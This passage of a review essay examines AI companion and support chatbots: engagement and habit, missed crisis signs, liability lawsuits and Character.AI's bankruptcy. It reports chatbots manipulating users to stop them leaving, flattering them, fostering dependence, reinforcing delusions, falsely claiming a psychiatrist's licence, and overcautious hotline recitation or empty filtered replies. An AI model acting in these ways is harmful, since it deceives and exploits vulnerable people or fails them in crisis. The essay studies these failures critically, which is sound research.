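*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is evidence against the idea that companions are addictive by nature. But the trial's companion may not have resembled PolyBuzz, and people who seek out a chatbot may be more likely to form a habit than volunteers assigned to one.

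Another defence is that heavy use reflects heavy need, just as people with bad headaches take more aspirin. Fang and colleagues found that people who had used companion apps before the trial became more dependent on ChatGPT during it, which suggests that some people bring the tendency with them. They adjusted for initial loneliness, and Zhang and colleagues similarly adjusted for wellbeing. These adjustments address differences between users at the start, but not troubles that arise later. The trial that took ChatGPT away avoids this problem because participants were randomly assigned to stop or continue, but its effect on loneliness was small and its participants mostly used AI for work.

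Great need could also justify heavy use if the contact met that need. A provider making this defence should be able to show that its heaviest users are improving, or at least declining more slowly than similar people without the app. The year-long Character.AI survey gives no sign of improvement.

The hardest argument to answer is *revealed preference*, the economic idea that we learn what people value from what they choose. If a man pays for Replika and opens it every night for a year, he presumably thinks it is worth his time, and he can judge that better than a researcher can. Critics have also worried about people spending too much time on novels and television.

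Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested this reasoning on social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They paid some American smartphone users to cut down for a few weeks, and gave others a tool for limiting their own future screen time. People kept using social media less after the payments stopped, which suggests that it is habit-forming. The limits cut use by about 16%, although nobody was paid to set them. People who already used social media only as much as they wanted would not need such a tool, so this drop suggests that many were using it more than they wanted to. The economists fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

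Most of the use in their estimate therefore passes the test, and revealed preference remains a fair guide to it, but not every hour is a considered choice. It is not known whether the share for AI companions is above or below 31%. There are some signs of the same problem with AI, such as the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who came to want the AI more while liking it less. The evidence on habit is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants who took a longer break from AI reported two weeks later that they were using it less than the one-day group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference was not statistically significant.

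Researchers could easily repeat the experiment on a companion app by offering users a tool to limit their use the following week, then recording how many accepted, how strict a limit they chose and whether they kept to it. This would measure overtreatment by users' own standards, so no outsider would have to decide how the widower should spend his evenings.

### Is the profit motive to blame?

Some popular companion apps discourage people from leaving, and heavy users tend to fare worse, but neither fact establishes that the pursuit of revenue causes the harm.

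Muldoon and Parke give the fullest account of why providers might encourage more contact than users need. They describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which developers can profit from prolonging the loneliness they promise to relieve, because dependent users bring in more revenue and data. Their article's title adapts the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's idea of cruel optimism, an attachment to something that stands in the way of the good life it seems to promise. They accept that the interests of companies and users partly coincide, but say they conflict when a company gains from deeper attachment at the expense of users' wellbeing. They exclude general assistants because the companies behind them have different incentives.

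This is a theory of incentives, and Muldoon and Parke don't test it against data. They claim that dependent users are more valuable, but that depends on how the company charges, and so does the incentive to prolong contact. The provider pays for the computing power each message uses, so on a flat monthly fee the most profitable subscriber may be one who rarely logs in, as at a gym. Heavy users are worth more to a company that sells adverts or charges for messages.

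The farewell audit comes closest to testing whether an app's source of revenue explains its behaviour, but the results are mixed. Flourish, the only app with no manipulative replies, was also the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. It is a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a social purpose as well as profit. But it is a single app, and its focus on wellness might explain the result regardless of how it makes money. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried adverts and sold extras, yet their rates of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5% to 59%. If the source of revenue explained the behaviour, we would expect those rates to be closer together.

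De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know how the tactics arise, or whether the designers know how common they are. A company might have instructed its chatbot to try to keep users from leaving, or the chatbot might have learned to do so as a by-product of being trained on engagement. It might also have picked up the behavior from its training data, since fiction includes many lovers who beg each other to stay. Knox and colleagues list training data as one of the causes of harmful traits in general. Only the first two explanations have much to do with revenue, and only the first would make the tactics deliberate.

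It is even harder to blame a business model when a chatbot replaces human contact. If ChatGPT can make people slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked a colleague, a chatbot that earns no revenue could do the same.

A company's records of its product tests would settle much of this, because they would show whether it measured loneliness or sleep alongside retention, and whether it ever kept a version that raised retention but worsened users' loneliness or sleep. Outsiders could run a cruder test without the company's cooperation by repeating the farewell audit every few months to see whether an app puts more pressure on users to stay when they say goodbye after it starts showing adverts or changes its prices.

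## Undertreatment: when support falls short of a serious need

AI support is undertreatment when a user needs a clinician, a crisis service or honest disagreement but gets only pleasant conversation. For example, an app may keep a depressed man talking until two in the morning and never suggest that he see a doctor.

In the economists' model, a seller can't overtreat and undertreat the same customer, because the customer has one problem and gets one treatment. AI support varies in both the amount of contact and the kind of help. The depressed man gets too much contact and too little help, and he may not notice the lack of help because each night's conversation brings some relief.

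He may never find out, because he can credit the app for a good month and blame his job for a bad one. The people around him may not notice either. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who, before her death, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend.

A lack of honest disagreement is even harder to notice. In late 2025 Anthropic had its new Claude models take over partway through old conversations in which earlier versions may have flattered the user, to see whether the new models would change course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that users sometimes felt this was excessive, and reduced the pushback in Opus. Many of the old conversations may have needed no correction, so 100%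 wasn't the target. But a user who gets less disagreement because earlier users disliked it has no way of knowing what they missed.

### How many users are in serious trouble

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It also compares an updated version of GPT-5 with the August 2025 version on difficult test conversations.

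| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Replies meeting OpenAI's rules, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, then 97% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of sign and used an automated system to flag conversations that matched them. It warns that such rare events are hard to count. If 15 users in 10,000 really are planning suicide, and the system flags all of them plus 10 others by mistake, two out of every five flags are false alarms. The figure also misses people who only hint, because it counts only explicit signs.

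The scores in the last column measure how often replies followed the company's own rules in conversations it chose for their difficulty. Clinicians who compared replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits the precision of any such score.

Surveys produce much higher figures because they cover a longer period and a narrower group. In a British poll of 2,000 adults for the charity Mental Health UK, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health. Of these users, 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

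### Signs that chatbots miss

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessive or compulsive behaviour. They paired each message with a simple test of a good reply. For example, when a user says they have lost their job and then asks about tall bridges in New York, a good reply doesn't name any.

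GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models gave appropriate replies less than 80% of the time, even with instructions drawn from clinical guidelines, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists. The models did worst on delusions. When a user claimed to be dead, none of them said that the user was alive. Five commercial therapy bots gave appropriate replies only about half the time, though each received only ten messages.

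Those models are old, and newer ones handle an explicit statement much better. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, and did so in the first reply in 99.7% of the conversations.

People in trouble don't always make such statements. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, written with three community mental-health support workers. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five worrying things in passing. For depression, these included poor sleep, little appetite and avoiding people.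 The researchers put all five in one message or spread them over 21 messages, and compared the final reply with the response the support workers expected.

| Model | Met the standard, signs in one message | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

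The support workers barely lowered their expectations when the signs were spread out. GPT-5.5 still made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the conversations outside its 3%, but in most scenarios the support workers wanted something firmer, such as an instruction to see a doctor.

The model that graded the replies was also a Claude, so it could have favoured Anthropic's models. However, one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing how the user had revealed the signs, and those grades closely matched the model's. Peart and colleagues suggest that companies may differ in how they weigh a user's welfare against the user's request, but they can't test this with their data.

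### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safety training can degrade over long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. The longer scenarios may have been harder, so length may not explain the whole difference.

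Clinicians struggle to say exactly where a conversation goes wrong. For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) had clinicians label conversations turn by turn, but the clinicians agreed so little that the researchers dropped the measure. Rein and colleagues also asked trained testers to hold 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each with a small Google model, deliberately looking for failures. Eighteen of the conversations contained at least one failure, most often flattery. In half of the 20, the model encouraged emotional dependence.

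By May 2026 OpenAI had added *safety summaries*, temporary notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs appeared in separate conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so we can't tell how often ChatGPT still fails. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they would do little for a user who is sleeping badly and avoiding friends. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 that summer without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so their results may understate how well ChatGPT performs.

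### Noticing a crisis without acting on it

For the main part of DistressBench, clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote users' messages for 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, with a weighted checklist for each. The median model of the 25 tested satisfied 71.4% of the checklist by weight, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, satisfied 88.4%. Models nearly always avoided harmful content but did much worse at calming the user, where the median model satisfied 46% of the criteria.

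Models often recognised a crisis without doing everything the clinicians wanted. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step towards getting help, such as naming the right service. The researchers read 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to human help in 94.5% of them, so the usual failure was incomplete advice. Longer replies tended to score higher, which might explain some of the best model's lead.

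Companion apps did much worse in a test of their public versions. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play six people in Singapore, from a teenage boy to an elderly widow, who were thinking about or planning suicide. Another model, GPT-5.4, checked each reply for nine kinds of harm, such as encouraging the plan or acting as a substitute for professional care.

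Replika and three Character.AI characters produced at least five instances of harm in 77% to 93% of 20-turn conversations. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.3, 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 17% for GPT-5.5 and 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the user was thinking about suicide but had no plan, the companion apps' coverage of crisis referrals was 5.4%, compared with 82.9% for the general assistants. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the danger less often when the user had a plan than when the user had none.

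These figures depend heavily on how GPT-5.4 labeled the conversations. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm but didn't check how GPT-5.4 applied them. Two of the six rejected the definition of substituting for professional care, the kind of harm that increased most when users had a plan. Even so, the gap between the companion apps and the safest assistants is too large for a few disputed labels to explain. Grok's result shows that a general assistant can do as badly as a companion app.

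### When the user refuses help

In Nepal and colleagues' test, the user declined every referral, up to ten times, with replies such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through nearly all ten refusals. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after one refusal in at least half of their conversations.

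Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. In all five comparisons between two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner. A provider that earns from continued use might well prefer this, since a user who finds a good therapist may stop needing the app. But a referral doesn't have to end the conversation, and most of the chatbots offered to keep talking. The study can't show whether revenue contributed to the change.

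A chatbot's persistence is also a poor measure of care. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash asked in only 0.7% of its replies once the user had changed the subject. Across all the chatbots, only 2% of the replies urging outside help asked what was stopping the user from getting it.

The finished product may behave differently from the model underneath. In March 2026 Common Sense Media (2026), an American child-safety group, found that Claude showed crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. Anthropic's product adds its own instructions and a crisis banner, which Nepal and colleagues' test left out. Common Sense Media later called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026). Days later, Chakarian (2026) covered a report that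 ChatGPT's product-level safeguards for teen suicide had failed to alert parents.

### The cost of proper help

In the economists' model, a seller who charges one price and isn't liable earns the most by giving everyone the cheap treatment. A chatbot conversation costs the provider very little, while keeping a clinician on call means paying a salary. Even having people read conversations is expensive. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

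Replika's history shows how a company can know about a need and decide not to meet it. According to a Harvard case study that Public Citizen cites, the company's research found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems like bipolar disorder, trauma, divorce or terminal illness. Its executives considered turning Replika into a mental-health app but decided against it, and founder Eugenia Kuyda pointed to the "health and PR risks" if a user came to harm.

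This was a reasonable worry, since a company that offers treatment takes on duties it may be unable to meet, including getting approval as a medical device in some cases. But struggling users remained customers even when the company decided not to offer treatment, so they were using a product that wasn't designed for their illnesses.

### What a purpose-built system achieved

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained the chatbot Therabot on mental-health conversations written for the purpose. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Michael Heinz and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 participants access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

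After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Across the four-week and eight-week assessments, the groups differed by 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety, and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating problems. Researchers usually call 0.8 a large effect. Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average, roughly 13 minutes a day, so a large benefit didn't require long hours of contact.

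Therabot's result was much better than that of the month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues, where ordinary conversations about personal matters had no measurable effect on people's emotional health. But the British participants were a cross-section of adults, and many had few symptoms to reduce. Therabot was also compared with a waiting list, which makes any treatment look better because people on the list know they are missing out and some may put off looking for other help.

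Moore and colleagues point out that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. A second model monitored conversations for crises, and clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent and corrected unsafe advice. The trial is therefore good evidence that a carefully supervised chatbot can relieve common symptoms, but it provides little evidence about the users in the crisis tests. The supervision is the expensive part, so a company copying Therabot would be tempted to leave it out.

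### When caution becomes a failure

A chatbot can also fail someone by being too cautious. In a simulated conversation from *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a young man who has dropped out of college writes at two in the morning. He says he doesn't want "a hotline slogan" but doesn't want to be alone with his thoughts either. One model replies to every message with lists of advice.

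A chatbot can recite a hotline number in one sentence, but the user may lose a conversation that was keeping them company. The referral is also easy to defend afterwards, because the provider has a record that the chatbot offered help. A provider worried about blame could therefore satisfy its lawyers and still undertreat the user. The most persistent chatbot in Nepal and colleagues' test came close to this by repeating its referral without asking much about the person.

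Some chatbots fail by not replying at all. In DistressBench, one model's safety filter returned an empty reply in 7.5% of conversations. It blocked 34.2% of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A test that rewards refusal would have scored all of these empty replies as successes.

Outright refusal seems rare in some newer systems. Anthropic reported that its late-2025 Claude models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests related to suicide or self-harm, such as questions about prevention research. That rate doesn't measure how often they give a stiff, official-sounding reply to someone who only wanted to talk.

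### People who would otherwise get no care

Many users have no therapist to turn to instead of a chatbot. Peart and colleagues note that just under half of people in England aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of common mental disorders were receiving medication or therapy in 2023. Of more than 14,000 people surveyed about community mental-health services there, 42% said their mental health had got worse while they waited for care. In the Mental Health UK poll, two thirds of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. These people can't know what would have happened without the chatbot, but dismissing their accounts would be a mistake.

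A mediocre chatbot may be better than no support, but providers shouldn't get to choose no support as the baseline for judging their product, because a better chatbot is often possible. In DistressBench, the best model met 74.6% of the criteria for calming the user, while the median model met 46%. Companies could probably close much of that gap without hiring clinicians, so long waiting lists for care don't excuse weak replies.

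For people who could get human care, a chatbot's support should be compared with that care. The provider can't know in advance which users these are, but its chatbot can ask whether they could get care and what is stopping them. Someone who can't afford a therapist needs a free service, while someone who is ashamed may need encouragement to book an appointment. The chatbots in Nepal and colleagues' test hardly ever asked about this.

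Comfort from a chatbot may also lead people to put off treatment. Peart and colleagues cite a three-week experiment with 1,364 American adults, in which people who used a deliberately flattering assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as close friends and family. A user who feels a little better after months of chatting might give up their place on a waiting list, and we can't tell from the chatbot trials so far how often that happens.

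## Liability and legal duties

In the laboratory markets, liability helped buyers more than any other safeguard because the rules prevented liable sellers from supplying too little. Outside the laboratory, an injured person has to sue. Lawsuits will keep providers honest only if a court can see the harm, find that the provider caused it, and judge that the provider fell below some standard of care, and only if the provider has enough money to pay. All four conditions are hard to meet for AI emotional support.

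### Harm, cause and the standard of care

Most of the lawsuits so far concern harms that leave records, such as a suicide or a stay in a psychiatric ward. A widower who has stopped visiting his brother because he talks to an app instead has nothing to show a judge and may not think of himself as harmed. Liability therefore applies mainly to undertreatment in a crisis. It doesn't stop overtreatment unless the seller also charges the same price however much treatment the user gets, and an app that charges by the month earns more the longer the user stays.

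Causation is even harder to prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 in every 100 lonely adults become depressed in a year, and that a badly designed app raises this to 12. Among a million lonely users, 120,000 become depressed, 20,000 of them because of the app. Any one depressed user therefore has about a 17% chance of being among the 20,000. American civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so a user who relied on these statistics alone would lose. If every user did so, the company would pay nothing for the 20,000 cases it caused. A record of the conversation can supply the missing evidence, but mostly when the chatbot's words bear directly on what the person did next.

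A therapist who ignores a suicide threat violates professional standards that other therapists can explain in court. There are no agreed equivalent standards for chatbots, and the clinicians who judged chatbots' replies for OpenAI and for DistressBench often disagreed. A jury wouldn't need experts to condemn a chatbot that encouraged a suicide, but it would have very little to go on in deciding whether, in a particular conversation, a chatbot should have told a user to see more of his friends.

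### The lawsuits

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had become deeply attached to Character.AI chatbots. According to ABC 17 News, Garcia alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when he began writing about self-harm.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of Garcia's lawsuit. Her ruling depended partly on whether a chatbot app is a product. Someone injured by a defective product usually doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, only that the defect existed and caused the injury. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for her complaints about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.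 Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

Flattery is hard to place on either side of Conway's line. Users encounter it as words in a conversation, but it results from how the developer trained the model, and researchers can measure it across thousands of replies. That makes it look more like a product defect than an offensive opinion. No appeals court has ruled on the question, because the case ended before trial. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle lawsuits by several families, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability (Fortune, 2026). The families came from Florida, Colorado, Texas and New York (Engadget, *Character.AI and Google settle with families in teen suicide and self-harm lawsuits*). Garcia's own case formally closed in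 October 2026. Other providers therefore did not learn which conduct would have made the companies liable or how large the damages would have been.

People have also sued over harm short of death. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), A.F. told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had endangered her autistic son's physical and mental health, and that the company had tried to move her lawsuit into private arbitration. It did so, she said, under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100. The company denied claiming a $100 cap. If courts enforced such terms, a provider could avoid most of its liability through its sign-up agreement.

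The best-known case involving a general-purpose assistant is Raine v. OpenAI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that his suicidal thoughts went back years, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

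The conversation logs help both sides. The 377 flags suggest that OpenAI could have known Adam was in danger, and few people injured by a product have such evidence of what its maker knew. The 100 referrals give OpenAI a good defense in court, whether or not any of them was likely to persuade him.

Seven more lawsuits were filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or breakdowns that the plaintiffs blamed on ChatGPT. A month later the heirs of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. If the heirs win, providers could be liable for harm to people who never used their product.

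States can sue chatbot providers without an injured family as plaintiff. Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.AI of encouraging suicide, isolation and psychological manipulation. Pennsylvania sued the company in May 2026 over a chatbot that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. It is much easier to prove that a chatbot falsely claimed a licence than that it made someone lonelier over a year, so Pennsylvania's approach may be more practical. However, it reaches only providers whose chatbots make false claims that can be checked.

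### When the provider can't pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such a company can't lose more than it has, so it has too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a provider has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A safeguard, such as clinicians on call, costs $3 million and cuts the chance to 4%. It prevents $6 million of harm on average, so it is worth buying. Whether the provider buys it depends on the provider's assets and on the legal rule. Under *strict liability* the provider pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was, while under *negligence* it pays only if it skipped the safeguard.

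| Company's assets | Saving from the safeguard, strict liability | Saving from the safeguard, negligence | Does it spend the $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1.2 million | $2 million | Under neither rule |
| $40 million | $2.4 million | $4 million | Only under negligence |
| $200 million | $6 million | $10 million | Under both |

The company with $20 million can lose only that much, so a safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster by six percentage points saves it an expected $1.2 million. A negligence rule works a little better because the safeguard then removes the company's liability instead of only making a lawsuit less likely.

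When victims have difficulty proving cause, the effect is the same as when a company has too little money to pay damages. If victims of the $200 million company win only one deserving case in five, its savings shrink to $1.2 million and $2 million, and it skips the safeguard just as the $20 million company does. A large provider of emotional support could therefore be judgment-proof in practice despite having plenty of money.

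Insurance helps only if the insurer checks how the company behaves. A company with few assets also has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay in full. Lawmakers could make the insurance compulsory, as most places do for drivers.

### The insolvency of Character.AI

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on 12 October 2026. This American procedure lets an insolvent company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets.

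Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* attributes Character.AI's bankruptcy to high development costs. The company itself told the court that its costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to continue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Its computing bill averaged $10 million a month in 2025, while its total monthly revenue never rose above $5.3 million. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. On those figures, it would have been in serious trouble even without any lawsuits.

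The lawsuits may still have prevented a rescue of Character.AI. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* that the company's bankers approached about 28 potential buyers or investors and heard repeatedly that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The only proposal did not lead to a deal. The banker who told the court this was arguing for a quick auction, so he had some reason to make the outlook sound bleak. But his explanation fits Shavell's argument, because a wealthy buyer would have had far more to lose from the next lawsuit than Character.AI did.

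In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired roughly a fifth of its staff, according to Class Law Group, a firm that represents plaintiffs. Press reports at the time indicated that much of the payment went to shareholders, so people with later claims couldn't easily reach it. Garcia sued the company two months later and also sued Google, which could afford any likely award.

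Disney agreed before the filing to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology, and 66 of the company's 86 employees accepted jobs at Disney. For the auction of the app itself, Character.AI chose an opening bidder called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. The firm had been set up the day before, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the firm's financial backer confidential, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

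The sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores that the company had given to users it flagged. The proposed agreement did not limit how the buyer could use the data or pass it on, or require the buyer to honour users' deletion requests, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

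Users of AI support can rarely check whether it is private, and the Character.AI case shows how a promise of privacy can fail. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that the attorneys general pointed out that the company had told users in its privacy policy that it did not sell personal information. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that, in a test by two consumer groups, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist had promised that anything the user shared would stay between them.

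In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai's platform and data. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard sale contract contained none of them. In November, 41 states and the District asked the judge to reject the Smirks and Pangs bid and its $350,000 breakup fee. At a minimum, they wanted the court to exclude from the sale children's conversations, other sensitive data, and the models trained on them.

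The demand about models matters because deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. The states relied on earlier orders by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In 2022, for example, the agency made the weight-loss company WW destroy algorithms built with young children's data.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of more than $32 million. Character.ai wrote in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer will receive no accounts or data of under-18s. It denied that it was selling to a data buyer, saying that adult users' data will move with the app so that they can keep their characters and chats. The states therefore appear to have won their main point about children's accounts. But the sale includes the AI models, and the company announced nothing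 about removing what they had learned from children. The judge was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

Under the US Bankruptcy Code, secured lenders are paid first from their collateral, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy itself, including lawyers and bankers, and then certain wages and taxes. Users with injury claims usually come after all of these, as general unsecured creditors, and share what is left in proportion to what the company owes them. Congress gave priority to people injured by drunk drivers, but not to people injured by defective products. The Sandy Hook families, who held about $1.5 billion in defamation judgments, were also general unsecured creditors in the broadcaster Alex Jones's bankruptcy, as ABI's *Alex Jones Estate Liquidation Gets Sandy Hook Families’ Vote* describes.

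Injured Character.AI users may do better than this ranking suggests. The company had about $59.4 million in the bank when it filed for bankruptcy (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney*), and the two winning bids would add more than $44 million beyond the $7.5 million Disney had already paid. Law360 puts the debts at more than $50 million, but that figure may leave out injury claims that no court has valued, and running costs and legal fees will reduce the cash. Insurers had also reimbursed the company for certain settlements. So it isn't a textbook judgment-proof company, although Pennsylvania and Kentucky, both among its 20 largest unsecured creditors, may compete with injured users for the same money.

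A bigger difficulty is that bankruptcy courts set a deadline for filing claims. A parent who has lost a child knows there is something to claim for, but a user who takes five years to see that the app had replaced their friends will miss the deadline. This is a particular risk with products whose effects are hard to judge. The company also asked to sell its assets free and clear of all claims, as it explained in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the app can go on earning money for a new owner while the people it harmed have to seek payment from the old company.

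### Duties that don't depend on proving harm

Legislators and regulators can avoid some of these problems by telling providers what to do in advance.

| Rules | Main duties for emotional support | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, from January 2026 | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a user could mistake it for a person; publish and follow a protocol on suicidal content; remind known minors every three hours to take a break | Injured users, who can claim $1,000 per violation or their actual loss, whichever is greater |
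| New York's companion law, from November 2025 | Have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services; tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours after that, that they aren't talking to a person | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| EU AI Act transparency rules, from August 2026 | Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Regulators |
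| EU Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026 | Compensate people harmed by defective software, including for medically recognised psychological harm | Injured users |
| China's rules on human-like AI, from July 2026 | Intervene in crises; alert users who seem dependent; remind anyone who has used the service for two hours without a break; let users leave at once | Regulators |

California's *private right of action* lets users sue under the statute themselves, which makes small injuries worth a lawsuit. If 10,000 users each proved one violation, the provider would owe at least $10 million, and no one would have to estimate the monetary value of harms such as loneliness. But each user must still show an injury that resulted from the violation, so causation remains difficult to prove.

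The European directive goes further. It lets a court presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. This would help a family who can't inspect the provider's systems, but not the depressed user in the invented example, because the chance that the app had harmed that user was 17%.

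Compliance with reminder rules is easy to check, but the reminders probably do little to protect users. In New York, a widower who talks to a companion chatbot for an hour every night would be told each time that it isn't a person, but he has probably never thought it was. In China, he would never reach the two-hour reminder, and he would get the dependence alert only if the provider noticed signs of dependence. A student who talks for four hours would be told something she already knows. The duty to have a crisis protocol is more useful because missed referrals matter most for people in danger, but a provider can formally comply by having a chatbot recite a hotline number.

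China's rule on leaving is the legal duty that most closely matches a problem researchers have measured. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (Yang, 2026) explains that providers may not obstruct users from leaving by continuing to engage them. This would seem to prohibit the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps' replies when users say goodbye. A regulator could test for these tactics quickly, without having to show that anyone was worse off.

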